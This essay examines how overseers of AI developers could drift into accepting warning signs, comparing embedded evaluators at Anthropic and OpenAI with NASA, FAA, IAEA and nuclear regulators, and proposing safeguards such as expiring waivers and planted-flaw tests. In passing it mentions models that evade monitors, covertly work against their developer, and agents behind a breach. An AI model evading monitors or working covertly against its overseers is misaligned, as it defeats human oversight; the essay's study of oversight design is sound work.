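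The FAA had nothing to sell, but it still leaned towards approval because people who did were doing part of its work. Boeing and the FAA both said the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee's staff took this as proof that the regulations were at fault, much as Vaughan had found that NASA could follow its procedures and still have a disaster.

### Access on the developer's terms

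The FAA could ground an aircraft by law. AI overseers rarely have comparable power, and they rely on developers even for access to what they are judging. In September 2026 Amodei pledged to give outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that both companies had at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

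Anthropic agreed to fairly generous terms with METR. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that a METR team had begun work inside the company. Reuters reports that the team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

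OpenAI's program, announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, involves four outside groups with separate agreements.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; publishes without approval |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Narrow access; needs approval to publish |
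| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which employees they may interview |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, with a test of its monitors to follow | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The company's own alignment tests | Six weeks; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
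| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers and will publish some findings |

Mother Jones noted in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI often approves each member of the research teams and can withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.) Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four teams seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with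 assessors over time.

Apollo may not publish something based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This restriction would matter in a case like Challenger's, because Roger Boisjoly's fear of cold O-rings was a judgement he could not put a number on. An evaluator who heard such a worry from an OpenAI engineer could report it only if the company confirmed it or the evaluator found proof that the engineer did not have.

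Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad the program exists and praises the choice of groups, but says the program does not meet Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part resembles contract work for OpenAI, which reportedly once considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

The evaluators had said beforehand what they needed. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argued that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development, and asked for access equal to an employee's. A day later, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it warned that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. In October, METR likewise described the ideal as access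 to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's.

Both then accepted less from OpenAI. That was probably sensible, since a narrow assessment is better than none and both can disclose its limits. The danger is that the evaluators will judge the terms of the second agreement against the pilot instead of against what they asked for in September and October. A slightly wider scope would then look like progress, and they would have less reason to keep pressing.

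### Who chooses and equips the evaluators

Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it examines and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR nearly meets the financial condition. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and the tokens (units of model use) it needs to run tests. Operational independence is harder when the company provides the evaluator's laptop and desk and decides whether the evaluator can return.

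UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares this access to that of the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. Those inspectors work for a public authority, and the banks cannot choose or remove them. Even so, Carmen Segarra, whom the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had assigned to Goldman Sachs, claimed that the New York Fed fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit.

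Choosing the evaluator can shift the standard even if no evaluator ever gives way. Suppose that ten groups can do the work, five strict and five lenient. After each round of assessments, a company declines to renew a strict group 30% of the time and a lenient one 10% of the time, and nobody replaces the groups that leave. The lenient groups' expected share after *n* rounds is roughly

0.9^*n* ÷ (0.9^*n* + 0.7^*n*)

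which comes to about 78% after five rounds, up from half at the start. Nobody has changed their mind or broken a rule. The real numbers are unknown, and there is no sign of this happening yet. METR had published an unflattering account of GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI signed with it again, and Apollo had cast doubt on Astra's good behaviour. Dropping either would also attract attention, which gives them some protection that a little-known firm would lack.

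Problems with staff and expertise develop more slowly. Barkett and colleagues argue that each year of progress widens the gap between what the companies can assess and what any outsider can. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had a version of this problem. They spent six days on site, but had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they warned had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

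Funding is also unsettled. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* who would pay the evaluators, most of which are non-profits. An evaluator can survive without a developer's fees if foundations or governments support it, but the developer must still give it access to its models.

### Governments that want the technology

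An international inspectorate or a joint project would answer to governments, which want advanced AI for their economies and armed forces. President Trump has praised AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" and, as CNBC reported, seems unwilling to hold back an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market.

The IAEA shows how strong this kind of pressure can be and how AI oversight might differ. Governments resisted inspections at home, but most gained nothing if another country built a bomb in secret, so they had some reason to want strict inspectors abroad. An AI body that supplied approved models to its members would lose much of that protection, because every member would benefit from an approval and be delayed by a refusal. Altman's proposed forum, which would use access to frontier models as leverage, could put its members in a similar position.

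Some governments would push against this pressure, because countries without a leading AI company would share the risks of a bad model but little of the profit. Australia, for example, is planning a tougher regulator than the United States has. A body that gave such countries real votes might resist the pressure better than one that depended on the US government.

### When approvals count as success

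An overseer can also end up with deadlines of its own. In 1992 Congress allowed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to charge drug companies fees. In return, the agency took on goals for how quickly it reviewed their drugs, which made late reviews a measurable failure. If the standards body that Hassabis proposed for AI came to control entry to the US market, every late review would delay a company's product, and the body could easily include the number of reviews it finished on time in its annual report.

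The FDA's critics have long complained of the opposite fault, that regulators are too cautious. An official who approves a harmful drug may face a public inquiry, while one who delays a useful drug seldom hears from the patients it would have helped. On this view, an AI overseer might also be too cautious.

I expect neither tendency to hold everywhere.

Whether an overseer errs towards approval or refusal depends on whether harm becomes visible and whether people trace it to the approval. A drug company also cannot sell a drug without the FDA's consent, whereas a developer can leave a voluntary AI body that refuses too often. As long as AI oversight is voluntary, the pressure to approve is likely to be stronger than it is at the FDA.

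Changing an overseer's mandate has only a limited effect. In 1996, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the FAA's duties. Two decades later, the FAA still certified the 737 MAX, which later had two fatal crashes.

### Who would tell an overseer that it was wrong?

Premise 4 is that outside feedback will be too weak to correct an overseer's mistakes. An evaluator that wrongly clears a model learns of its mistake only if the model does harm, someone notices, and someone connects the harm with what the evaluator missed. The premise can hold even though developers received a great deal of criticism in 2026, because that criticism was about developers, not their evaluators. For example, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control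 and an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety.

Several evaluators working on the same model could check one another, but OpenAI's four have mostly separate assignments. If Transluce overlooks a flaw in the company's alignment tests, nobody else in the program has the job of finding it. Publication helps somewhat. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four developers, METR told readers whether any redaction had hidden something important to its conclusions.

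Employees who disagree are another source of correction, and two episodes at OpenAI in October offer some evidence of how well it works. Because OpenAI is a developer, the evidence about overseers is only indirect.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports on a dozen major launches, resigned and explained why in The Atlantic. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes his view that the company "has thrived by trial and error". In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, he said that releasing models and learning from the results had worked well for chatbots, but that agents that act in the world need the kind of redundancy that prevents one tired mechanic from causing a disaster at an airport or a nuclear power station.

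OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct", while a colleague who posts as roon defended gradual release as a great success that had itself revealed the danger. Robinson describes past success creating false assurance, but his former colleagues' willingness to argue about it in public suggests that the company had not fully settled into its habits.

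The second episode is harder to interpret. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, that their misconduct went beyond sharing it with an outside safety group, and that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns. The researchers believe the real reason was their safety advocacy. Balesni and Korbak pointed to their communication with third-party evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

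In a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the three asked the company to keep its promise of embedded auditors, preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning, and clarify how employees may work with outside groups. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with their recommendations. When Mowshowitz wrote about the case, OpenAI had not publicly explained the further misconduct, so outsiders could not decide between the two accounts.

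Whoever is right, evaluators may hear less from employees, who will tend to avoid conversations when they don't know which ones are safe. Von Arx told NPR that employees are the people who show an evaluator its blind spots. Departures can also shift a standard through the turnover that Barnett and Finnemore describe, because the people most troubled by a practice are often the first to leave. However, Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and guessed that they made up 8 to 10% of the staff at frontier companies. Concern on that scale suggests that deviance is not thoroughly normalized in the industry.

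### Four kinds of overseer

Barnett and Finnemore's three conditions for failure, a vague mission, weak feedback and strong professionalism, apply unevenly to the bodies that people have proposed.

| Body | Mission | Feedback | Professional training | Main pressure to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluator, such as METR | Fairly clear, if it tests specific claims | Critics and other evaluators can read its reports, but rarely learn what it missed | Small field, similar skills to the developers' | Needs permission for the next assessment |
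| Inspectorate, on the IAEA's model | Clear, but possibly too narrow | Weak where inspectors cannot look | Strong | Member states |
| Standards setter, such as the planned Standards Authority | Vague, because its backers may disagree about how safe is safe enough | Slow, because failures happen at the companies that apply its standards | Strong, with many experts from industry | Companies that fund it and could ignore it |
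| Joint project | Vague, because it must build advanced models, share them and judge their safety | Weakest, with no comparable project outside | Strongest, because builders and judges share an employer | Its own schedule and its members' demands |

The joint project is the most exposed. It is the only one of the four that would have a product to launch, so the objection that an overseer sells nothing does not apply to it. Its safety staff would work, as NASA's did, for the organization that wanted to proceed. It would also have no rival to compare itself with. When OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute got conflicting results on Astra, everyone could see that one test might be missing something. A project that had absorbed the leading companies and much of the available expertise would seldom see such a conflict unless its members kept their own testing institutes.

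A standards setter comes second, because its mistakes would be the hardest to see. If it gradually loosened a limit in its standard, every company that met the new limit would be in compliance, as the 737 MAX was. Outside evaluators are under more direct pressure, but there are several of them, and one that grew tolerant would stand out beside the others. The inspectorate would usually fail by missing what it was never allowed to look for, as in Iraq.

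These rankings are an inference from the designs, since three of the four bodies do not yet exist for AI.

### The case for a joint project

Defenders of a joint project can answer that it would remove the worst source of pressure, which is competition. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because a rival might be just as advanced, and Altman told his staff that OpenAI could not yield to competitors. Boeing modified the 737 because Airbus had moved first. A single project could stop for a year without giving anyone else the lead. NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months after Challenger, whereas OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted weeks.

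The argument is serious, but NASA's history also shows a weakness in it. The shuttle had no commercial competitor for carrying astronauts, yet NASA still pushed for twenty-four flights a year in the 1980s and a space station deadline in 2004 because it had made promises to the politicians who funded it. It took its long pause after losing a crew. A joint project would make similar promises to its members, and it would also be in a race if a powerful country stayed outside.

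So a joint project could be more prone to normalization and still be safer overall, if ending the race removed more risk than letting the project judge its own work added. Nobody has the evidence to make that comparison, and the answer would depend heavily on whether someone outside the project could halt it.

### Don't people in AI safety already know this history?

Many AI overseers know at least part of the lesson of the shuttle losses. Apollo Research based its principles partly on auditing practice in other high-stakes industries, and METR wrote in advance that a sudden fall in misbehaviour might worry it. An overseer whose founders expect normalization should be quicker to notice it than NASA was in 1984.

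Robinson's experience is a reason for caution. In three and a half years at OpenAI, as far as he knew, he never met a colleague who had worked on aircraft safety or on preventing nuclear meltdowns. Knowing the story of Challenger is different from having run a review that stopped something. NASA's managers in 2003 knew more about Challenger than anyone in AI does, yet they asked engineers to prove that Columbia was in danger. Barkett and colleagues treat naming the process as a prerequisite for other measures, which seems about right.

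An AI overseer could come to accept warning signs that its founders would have refused, because it can face pressure even without a product of its own and would rarely learn what it had missed. This argument does not establish that this will happen, or how soon. It is strongest for a joint project and for bodies that need a developer's permission to inspect, and weakest for a public regulator with its own staff, legal access and the power to refuse. The FAA had most of those advantages but had delegated much of the work.

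## Safeguards and how they have worked

Anyone designing a body to oversee AI can borrow from industries that have spent decades trying to keep warning signs from becoming routine. Seven safeguards interrupt, at different points, the sequence from warning signal to launch that Vaughan found at NASA, but only some of them have a counterpart in AI.

| Safeguard | What it interrupts | Nearest AI version in late 2026 |
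|---|---|---|
| Technical authority with no schedule to meet | Acceptance by the people who have a deadline | Vetoes for senior reviewers inside OpenAI |
| Limits that only a separate body can change | Review against a baseline that has moved | None; developers revise their own limits |
| Public waivers that expire | Reuse of an old acceptance | None |
| Positive evidence of safety before proceeding | Launch by default | OpenAI's safety cases for training, still unfinished |
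| Written answers to dissent | Review that passes over an objection | Dissent reports inside OpenAI |
| Separate accident investigators | Return to normal after an incident | Investigations at the developer's invitation |
| Confidential incident reporting | Loss of the signal before anyone acknowledges it | Mandatory reports to officials, without immunity |

### An engineering authority with no launch date

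The Columbia Board thought the shuttle program had too much freedom to excuse its own problems. The Board recommended an independent technical authority that would set engineering requirements, have sole power to waive them, and decide what counted as an anomaly. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. If this authority had existed in October 2002, the program could not have decided for itself to treat the foam loss on STS-112 as an "action" instead of an anomaly.

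NASA set up an authority of this kind under its chief engineer in early 2005. By 2006 it had moved much of the authority's power to engineers at the field centers who did not report to program managers. The first flight after Columbia had shed a large piece of foam, and NASA had grounded the shuttle for most of another year. At the readiness review for the next flight, in June 2006, chief engineer Christopher Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor both voted against launching because foam around some brackets on the tank could still come off. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Neither appealed, because the crew could take refuge on the space station if foam damaged the orbiter. The flight landed safely.

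The new authority did not stop that launch, but it did make the head of the agency hear the objection and make the decision in his own name. In 1986, nobody above Marshall had known of Thiokol's objections.

Boeing's Starliner capsule was a harder test. NASA pays Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the space station, and in June 2024 Starliner took its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, there. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time the capsule could not move forward. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), thrusters had also failed on both earlier test flights, which carried no crew. NASA's investigators wrote that the agency had accepted the risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues". Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said inquiries into the earlier flights had often stopped before finding the cause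 and accepted a problem as an unexplained anomaly.

NASA had technical authorities throughout this period, but the program still flew a crew in a capsule with a fault that nobody could explain. NASA admits that wanting two companies able to reach the station influenced engineering decisions. For 41 months of the five years before the flight, the scheduled launch was less than six months away. Some interviewees felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, much as engineers had to during Columbia's last flight. Roberto (2026), a management scholar who had studied Columbia, highlighted the report's finding that leaders at NASA and Boeing had communicated a "posture of risk acceptance".

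Once the crew was aboard the station, NASA was more careful than it had been with Columbia. It tested thrusters on the ground over the summer and brought the Starliner capsule home empty in September. Another thruster failed during the descent, and the loss of one more would have killed a crew had one been aboard. Wilmore and Williams waited for a SpaceX capsule, so a trip planned for eight to 14 days lasted about nine months. The decision to return Starliner empty was easier than the one NASA faced in 2003 because another spacecraft was available.

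NASA did not classify the flight as a mishap until February 2026. Charlie Precourt, a member of its outside safety panel, said that declaring a mishap early would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide how the crew came home. From this record, a technical authority seems better at getting an objection heard by senior leaders than at stopping a program from flying again with an unexplained fault.

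The equivalent in AI would be an official who can stop a training run or a release and is not responsible for meeting launch dates. OpenAI comes closest. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out guidelines for the company's largest reinforcement learning runs. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary on Wallstreetcn, lists the senior reviewers as the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each with a veto. They are still executives of a company that wants to release its models. No outside body has comparable power over a developer.

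### Limits that only another body can change

American nuclear plants run under technical specifications, which are limits written into each plant's licence. If a plant exceeds one, its operators must correct the problem within a set time or shut the reactor down, and only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can amend the limit. Reviews therefore compare each reading with the licensed limit, and an operator cannot justify a reading by arguing that it is close to the previous one.

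Such limits still depend on the body that enforces them. The licence of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio allowed no leakage through the wall of the reactor's cooling system. Boric acid from small leaks had been collecting on the reactor's lid for years, and plant staff had come to treat it as a cleaning problem. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of December for an inspection, then agreed to wait until mid-February. In March workers found that acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel, leaving a lining about three-eighths of an inch thick to hold the pressure. The agency's inspector general concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense.

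AI developers write and amend their own limits. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it will update the document as its processes and legal requirements change. California's frontier AI law of 2025 requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to such a framework within 30 days. Critics can read the changes, but the law gives nobody the power to reject them. The bill that Anthropic sent to Congress would set a limit in statute, which only legislators could change.

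### Waivers that expire in public

Airlines routinely fly with some equipment out of order. A document called the minimum equipment list names what an aircraft can fly without and sets a deadline for each repair, often three, ten or 120 days. An airline can extend some of these deadlines, but it can't keep flying past one just because the last flight went well.

The FAA also publishes requests for exemptions from its design rules, so outsiders can object. In 2023 Boeing asked for a temporary exemption for the 737 MAX 7, whose engine covers could overheat and break apart if pilots left the anti-icing system on too long in dry air. Senator Tammy Duckworth and others opposed it. Boeing withdrew the request in January 2024, weeks after a panel blew out of another MAX in flight. The accident probably did as much to change Boeing's mind as the public notice, which had made it possible for Duckworth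 to object.

If NASA had made each of the shuttle's 3,233 waivers on critical parts expire after two years, its engineers would have had about 1,600 renewals to review each year, or six or seven every working day. Reviewers with that load would soon approve renewals out of habit. A register is more useful when it covers a short list of requirements that the organization intends to enforce.

No AI developer or overseer keeps a public register like this. An entry for GPT-6.2 Astra might record that in some tests it evaded monitors better than its predecessor did, that wider monitoring was meant to compensate, and which official accepted the tradeoff. The acceptance should expire with the next model rather than on a set date, because new models come out more often than most regulators meet. OpenAI would have to state a minimum level of monitorability before anyone could fill in the entry.

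### Evidence of safety before each step

A safety case requires the people who want to proceed to argue that doing so is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy" in a given context. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform burned in 1988, killing 167 people. An operator must show how it has identified and controlled the major hazards, and a regulator must accept the case before the platform can work.

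Preparing a safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that they had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years, and had treated the job as paperwork.

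*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI's paper of September 2026 says that structured safety documentation should be in place before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

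According to 卜, the documents must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. A newly discovered problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan to pause every affected run. NASA had no equivalent in 1982, when Marshall stopped counting on the second O-ring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that OpenAI recommends setting limits on test awareness above which a model could not advance, and hiding a model's reasoning from the programs that grade it.

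Those guidelines cover training but not deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz doubted that the September plan would be enough but thought it would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI carried it out in full.

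Unlike in offshore oil, the safety case does not need a regulator's acceptance. The Nimrod's history also suggests that outside readers should check whether a safety case rests mainly on a model's resemblance to its predecessor. Such a case would fail the standard that Barkett and colleagues recommend, which treats past deployments as "precedent rather than proof" and calls for fresh evidence for each generation of models.

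### What the new auditors would check

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Its four layers are controls inside the company, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it sets up no common auditor and specifies no testing method.

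How the auditor's task is worded matters more than the fact that it is voluntary. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This assessment is useful, and a company could fail it, as OpenAI might have in July when its monitoring did not cover the cybersecurity tests. But the company decides how these safeguards are meant to operate. An auditor with the same instructions at Marshall in 1985 would have found anomalies logged, reviews held and most waivers signed, and would have had no reason to ask why a joint that should never burn was burning on most flights.

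A law can go further because a company cannot withdraw from it when the findings are unwelcome. California's legislators removed an audit requirement from their frontier AI bill before passing it in 2025, but Illinois now has an audit law. How well the Illinois law guards against normalization will depend on who chooses the auditors and whether they may judge the standard itself as well as compliance with it. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its November agreements with four outside assessors as fulfilling the accord.

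### Answering dissent in writing

NASA engineer Rodney Rocha never sent his angriest email about Columbia, and nobody had to answer the requests for photographs that his colleagues sent. Barkett and colleagues propose that an organization document each safety objection, answer it in writing, and pass it up a chain separate from the managers under pressure to ship. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run such a system for decades. An employee who disagrees with a decision can file a "differing professional opinion", and a panel must examine it and reply.

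Staff who use the process get an answer, but they may not change the decision. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used it to argue that the plant should close until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The panel that reviewed his case disagreed. The process takes staff time and did not change the decision in his case, but it produced a reasoned reply that others could criticize.

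Under OpenAI's guidelines, once a safety case is complete, another member of the team looks for holes in it and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk. The people running the training must respond. This would help in a room like Thiokol's, where nobody spoke when NASA asked for objections. However, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth found in experiments that people assigned to play devil's advocate stimulated less original thinking than people who truly disagreed.

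A company therefore also needs sincere objectors who feel safe objecting. Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed within days of publishing its guidelines, had co-led the safety cases program. Korbak, Wang and Balesni call the freedom to work with outside experts without fear "an essential safety mechanism" in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, colleagues who are unsure how secure their jobs are may write milder reports.

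### Investigators who do not regulate

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country but has no regulatory power. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s. It publishes its findings, and the department must respond to its recommendations within 90 days.

An independent accident investigator, such as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), interrupts the return to normal after an incident, when the people responsible would like to repair the damage and carry on. It can also criticize the regulator, which otherwise gets little feedback of that kind. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, injuring several people but killing none, the NTSB faulted the FAA's oversight as well as Boeing.

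The NTSB is limited because it can only recommend changes. After a fuel tank exploded on a TWA Boeing 747 in 1996, killing 230 people, it urged the FAA to reduce flammable vapour in tanks, but the FAA did not require this until 2008. NTSB investigations also often last more than a year, and several generations of AI models could appear in that time.

AI has no equivalent of aviation's independent accident investigators. METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI gave them access. OpenAI's guidelines promise public findings after serious incidents, along with experiments to find the cause, such as repeating a training run with one ingredient removed. These investigations would be useful if done well, but OpenAI would be investigating itself. Aviation also separates accident investigation from legal liability, which AI does not, according to the newsletter Regroup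 Playbook. It reports that aviation regulators still punish gross negligence, but not honest mistakes or transparent reporting. An AI developer facing lawsuits over its incidents has strong reasons to say as little as it can.

### Confidential reports

In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Washington misread an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The FAA started a reporting program the following year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, a neutral party, began running the program for the FAA.

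In the Aviation Safety Reporting System, NASA staff remove names before they share a report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The system has received more than two million reports. Because reporting is voluntary, investigators cannot use the reports to measure how common a problem is. They also cannot ask the reporter questions once the names are removed.

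After Challenger, NASA set up a confidential reporting channel for its workforce, but it did not prevent the loss of Columbia. People at NASA already knew that foam was falling off the shuttle's fuel tank. Confidential reporting helps when a warning doesn't reach the people who need it, but it does much less when everyone has seen the warning and stopped worrying about it.

A reporting system that gave engineers at every company immunity for honest reports, and was run by someone with no power over them, would suit a case like the Hugging Face breach. One OpenAI team saw the agents' message board, but the company did not act in time. California's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office and to give some employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. Neither requirement creates such a system.

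### When a fixed limit is wrong

A limit set early may be far too strict or too loose, and an overseer that can never change it will lose its authority once everyone can see the mistake. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, describes OpenAI's suggested limits on future systems, which would change as confidence in safety improves and human abilities grow. OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but it does not specify a threshold.

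Confidence is a poor trigger for revision because normalization produces confidence too. Evidence would be better, and Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI's own case for standards that give "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". The rule for twin-engine airliners shows how such a revision can work. In 1985 the FAA allowed flights up to two hours from an airport if engines of that type shut down in flight no more than about 0.05 times per 1,000 hours. In 1988 it allowed three hours, but required a rate of about 0.02. The chance that the remaining engine also fails on the way to an airport is roughly the hours multiplied by the rate:

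2 × 0.05 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0001

3 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000 = 0.00006

The permitted distance grew by half while the risk it controlled fell by 40%. NASA, by contrast, raised its limit for tolerable erosion without showing that the risk of losing a shuttle had stayed the same.

A revision rule for an AI limit could contain the following:

1. The limit states the harm it guards against and the acceptable risk of that harm. The number can move, but the acceptable risk stays put unless legislators or member states change it.
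2. The overseer names in advance the evidence that would justify a change, such as the share of planted sabotage that monitors catch.
3. A body that neither builds nor tests the models makes the decision and publishes its reasons, including any dissent.
4. A looser limit applies only to models whose testing begins after the change, so nobody can move it to clear a model that is waiting. A stricter one applies at once.
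5. Each revision shows the new limit beside the original and every one in between.
6. A looser limit lapses after a set time unless the body renews it.

The fifth item would have exposed the hypothetical overseer that let each model misbehave 1.5 times as often as the last. The drawback of the fourth is that if a limit turns out to be foolish, a useful and harmless model will have to wait until the overseer changes the rule. In such a case, the overseer could grant a waiver with an expiry date and list it on the public register.

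### Independence without insulation

Keeping oversight staff independent of a developer may protect their judgement, but it may also leave them knowing too little to judge. The Starliner inquiry found that one of the root causes was NASA's hands-off approach early in the program, when it meant to buy flights as a service. Aerospace America quotes the finding that this left the agency without the knowledge "required to confidently certify a human-rated spacecraft". When Boeing's evidence proved thin, NASA could not fill the gaps itself.

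*Accountability and bureaucratic pathologies in international organizations* recommends more accountability, but an overseer that answers to the companies it inspects has lost its independence. It makes sense for the overseer's money, appointments and decisions to come from outside those companies, and for its information to come from as close to the work as possible. The bank examiners whom Anthropic cites work under this kind of arrangement, though the dispute over Carmen Segarra's dismissal shows that it needs protecting.

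It is harder to give overseers feedback on their own mistakes, because most missed warnings never come to light. One way is to plant a problem and test whether they catch it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams did, and the fourth, which could use the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not.

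Suppose an outside body plants 20 such flaws over a year and the overseer finds 12, a detection rate of about 60%. By the formula for inspections in the IAEA's case, one clean report then multiplies the odds that a model has no such flaw by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 2.5. With only 20 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, and the multiplier anywhere from about 1.6 to 5. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Even so, the overseer would learn something about its blind spots before an accident, which NASA's reviewers and the IAEA's inspectors never did.

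### Can more rules cure a failure of rule-following?

A sceptic could argue that dissent reports, registers and safety cases only give an organization more forms to complete, since people at NASA normalized O-ring erosion through forms, reviews and waivers. Barkett and colleagues say that new rules and compliance requirements are unlikely to be enough on their own. David Robinson, the departed author of OpenAI's safety reports, similarly blames culture rather than a missing rule, according to the summary in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Several cases support the sceptic. Davis-Besse had strict limits, the Nimrod had a safety case, and NASA had both its post-Columbia reforms and an earlier review of Starliner's first flight, which NASA says had already found organizational problems in Boeing's work.

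The objection is strongest against rules that add a task but leave the same people judging the evidence against the same baseline. The accord's audit of whether controls work "as intended" is close to this kind of rule. Other rules change who decides, what they compare the evidence with, or what happens if nobody acts. For example, an activity stops when its waiver expires unless someone makes a fresh case for it, and a pause triggered by an unanswered alert does not depend on anyone feeling alarmed. People who follow these rules faithfully will sometimes stop, while those who faithfully followed NASA's rules nearly always went ahead with the launch.

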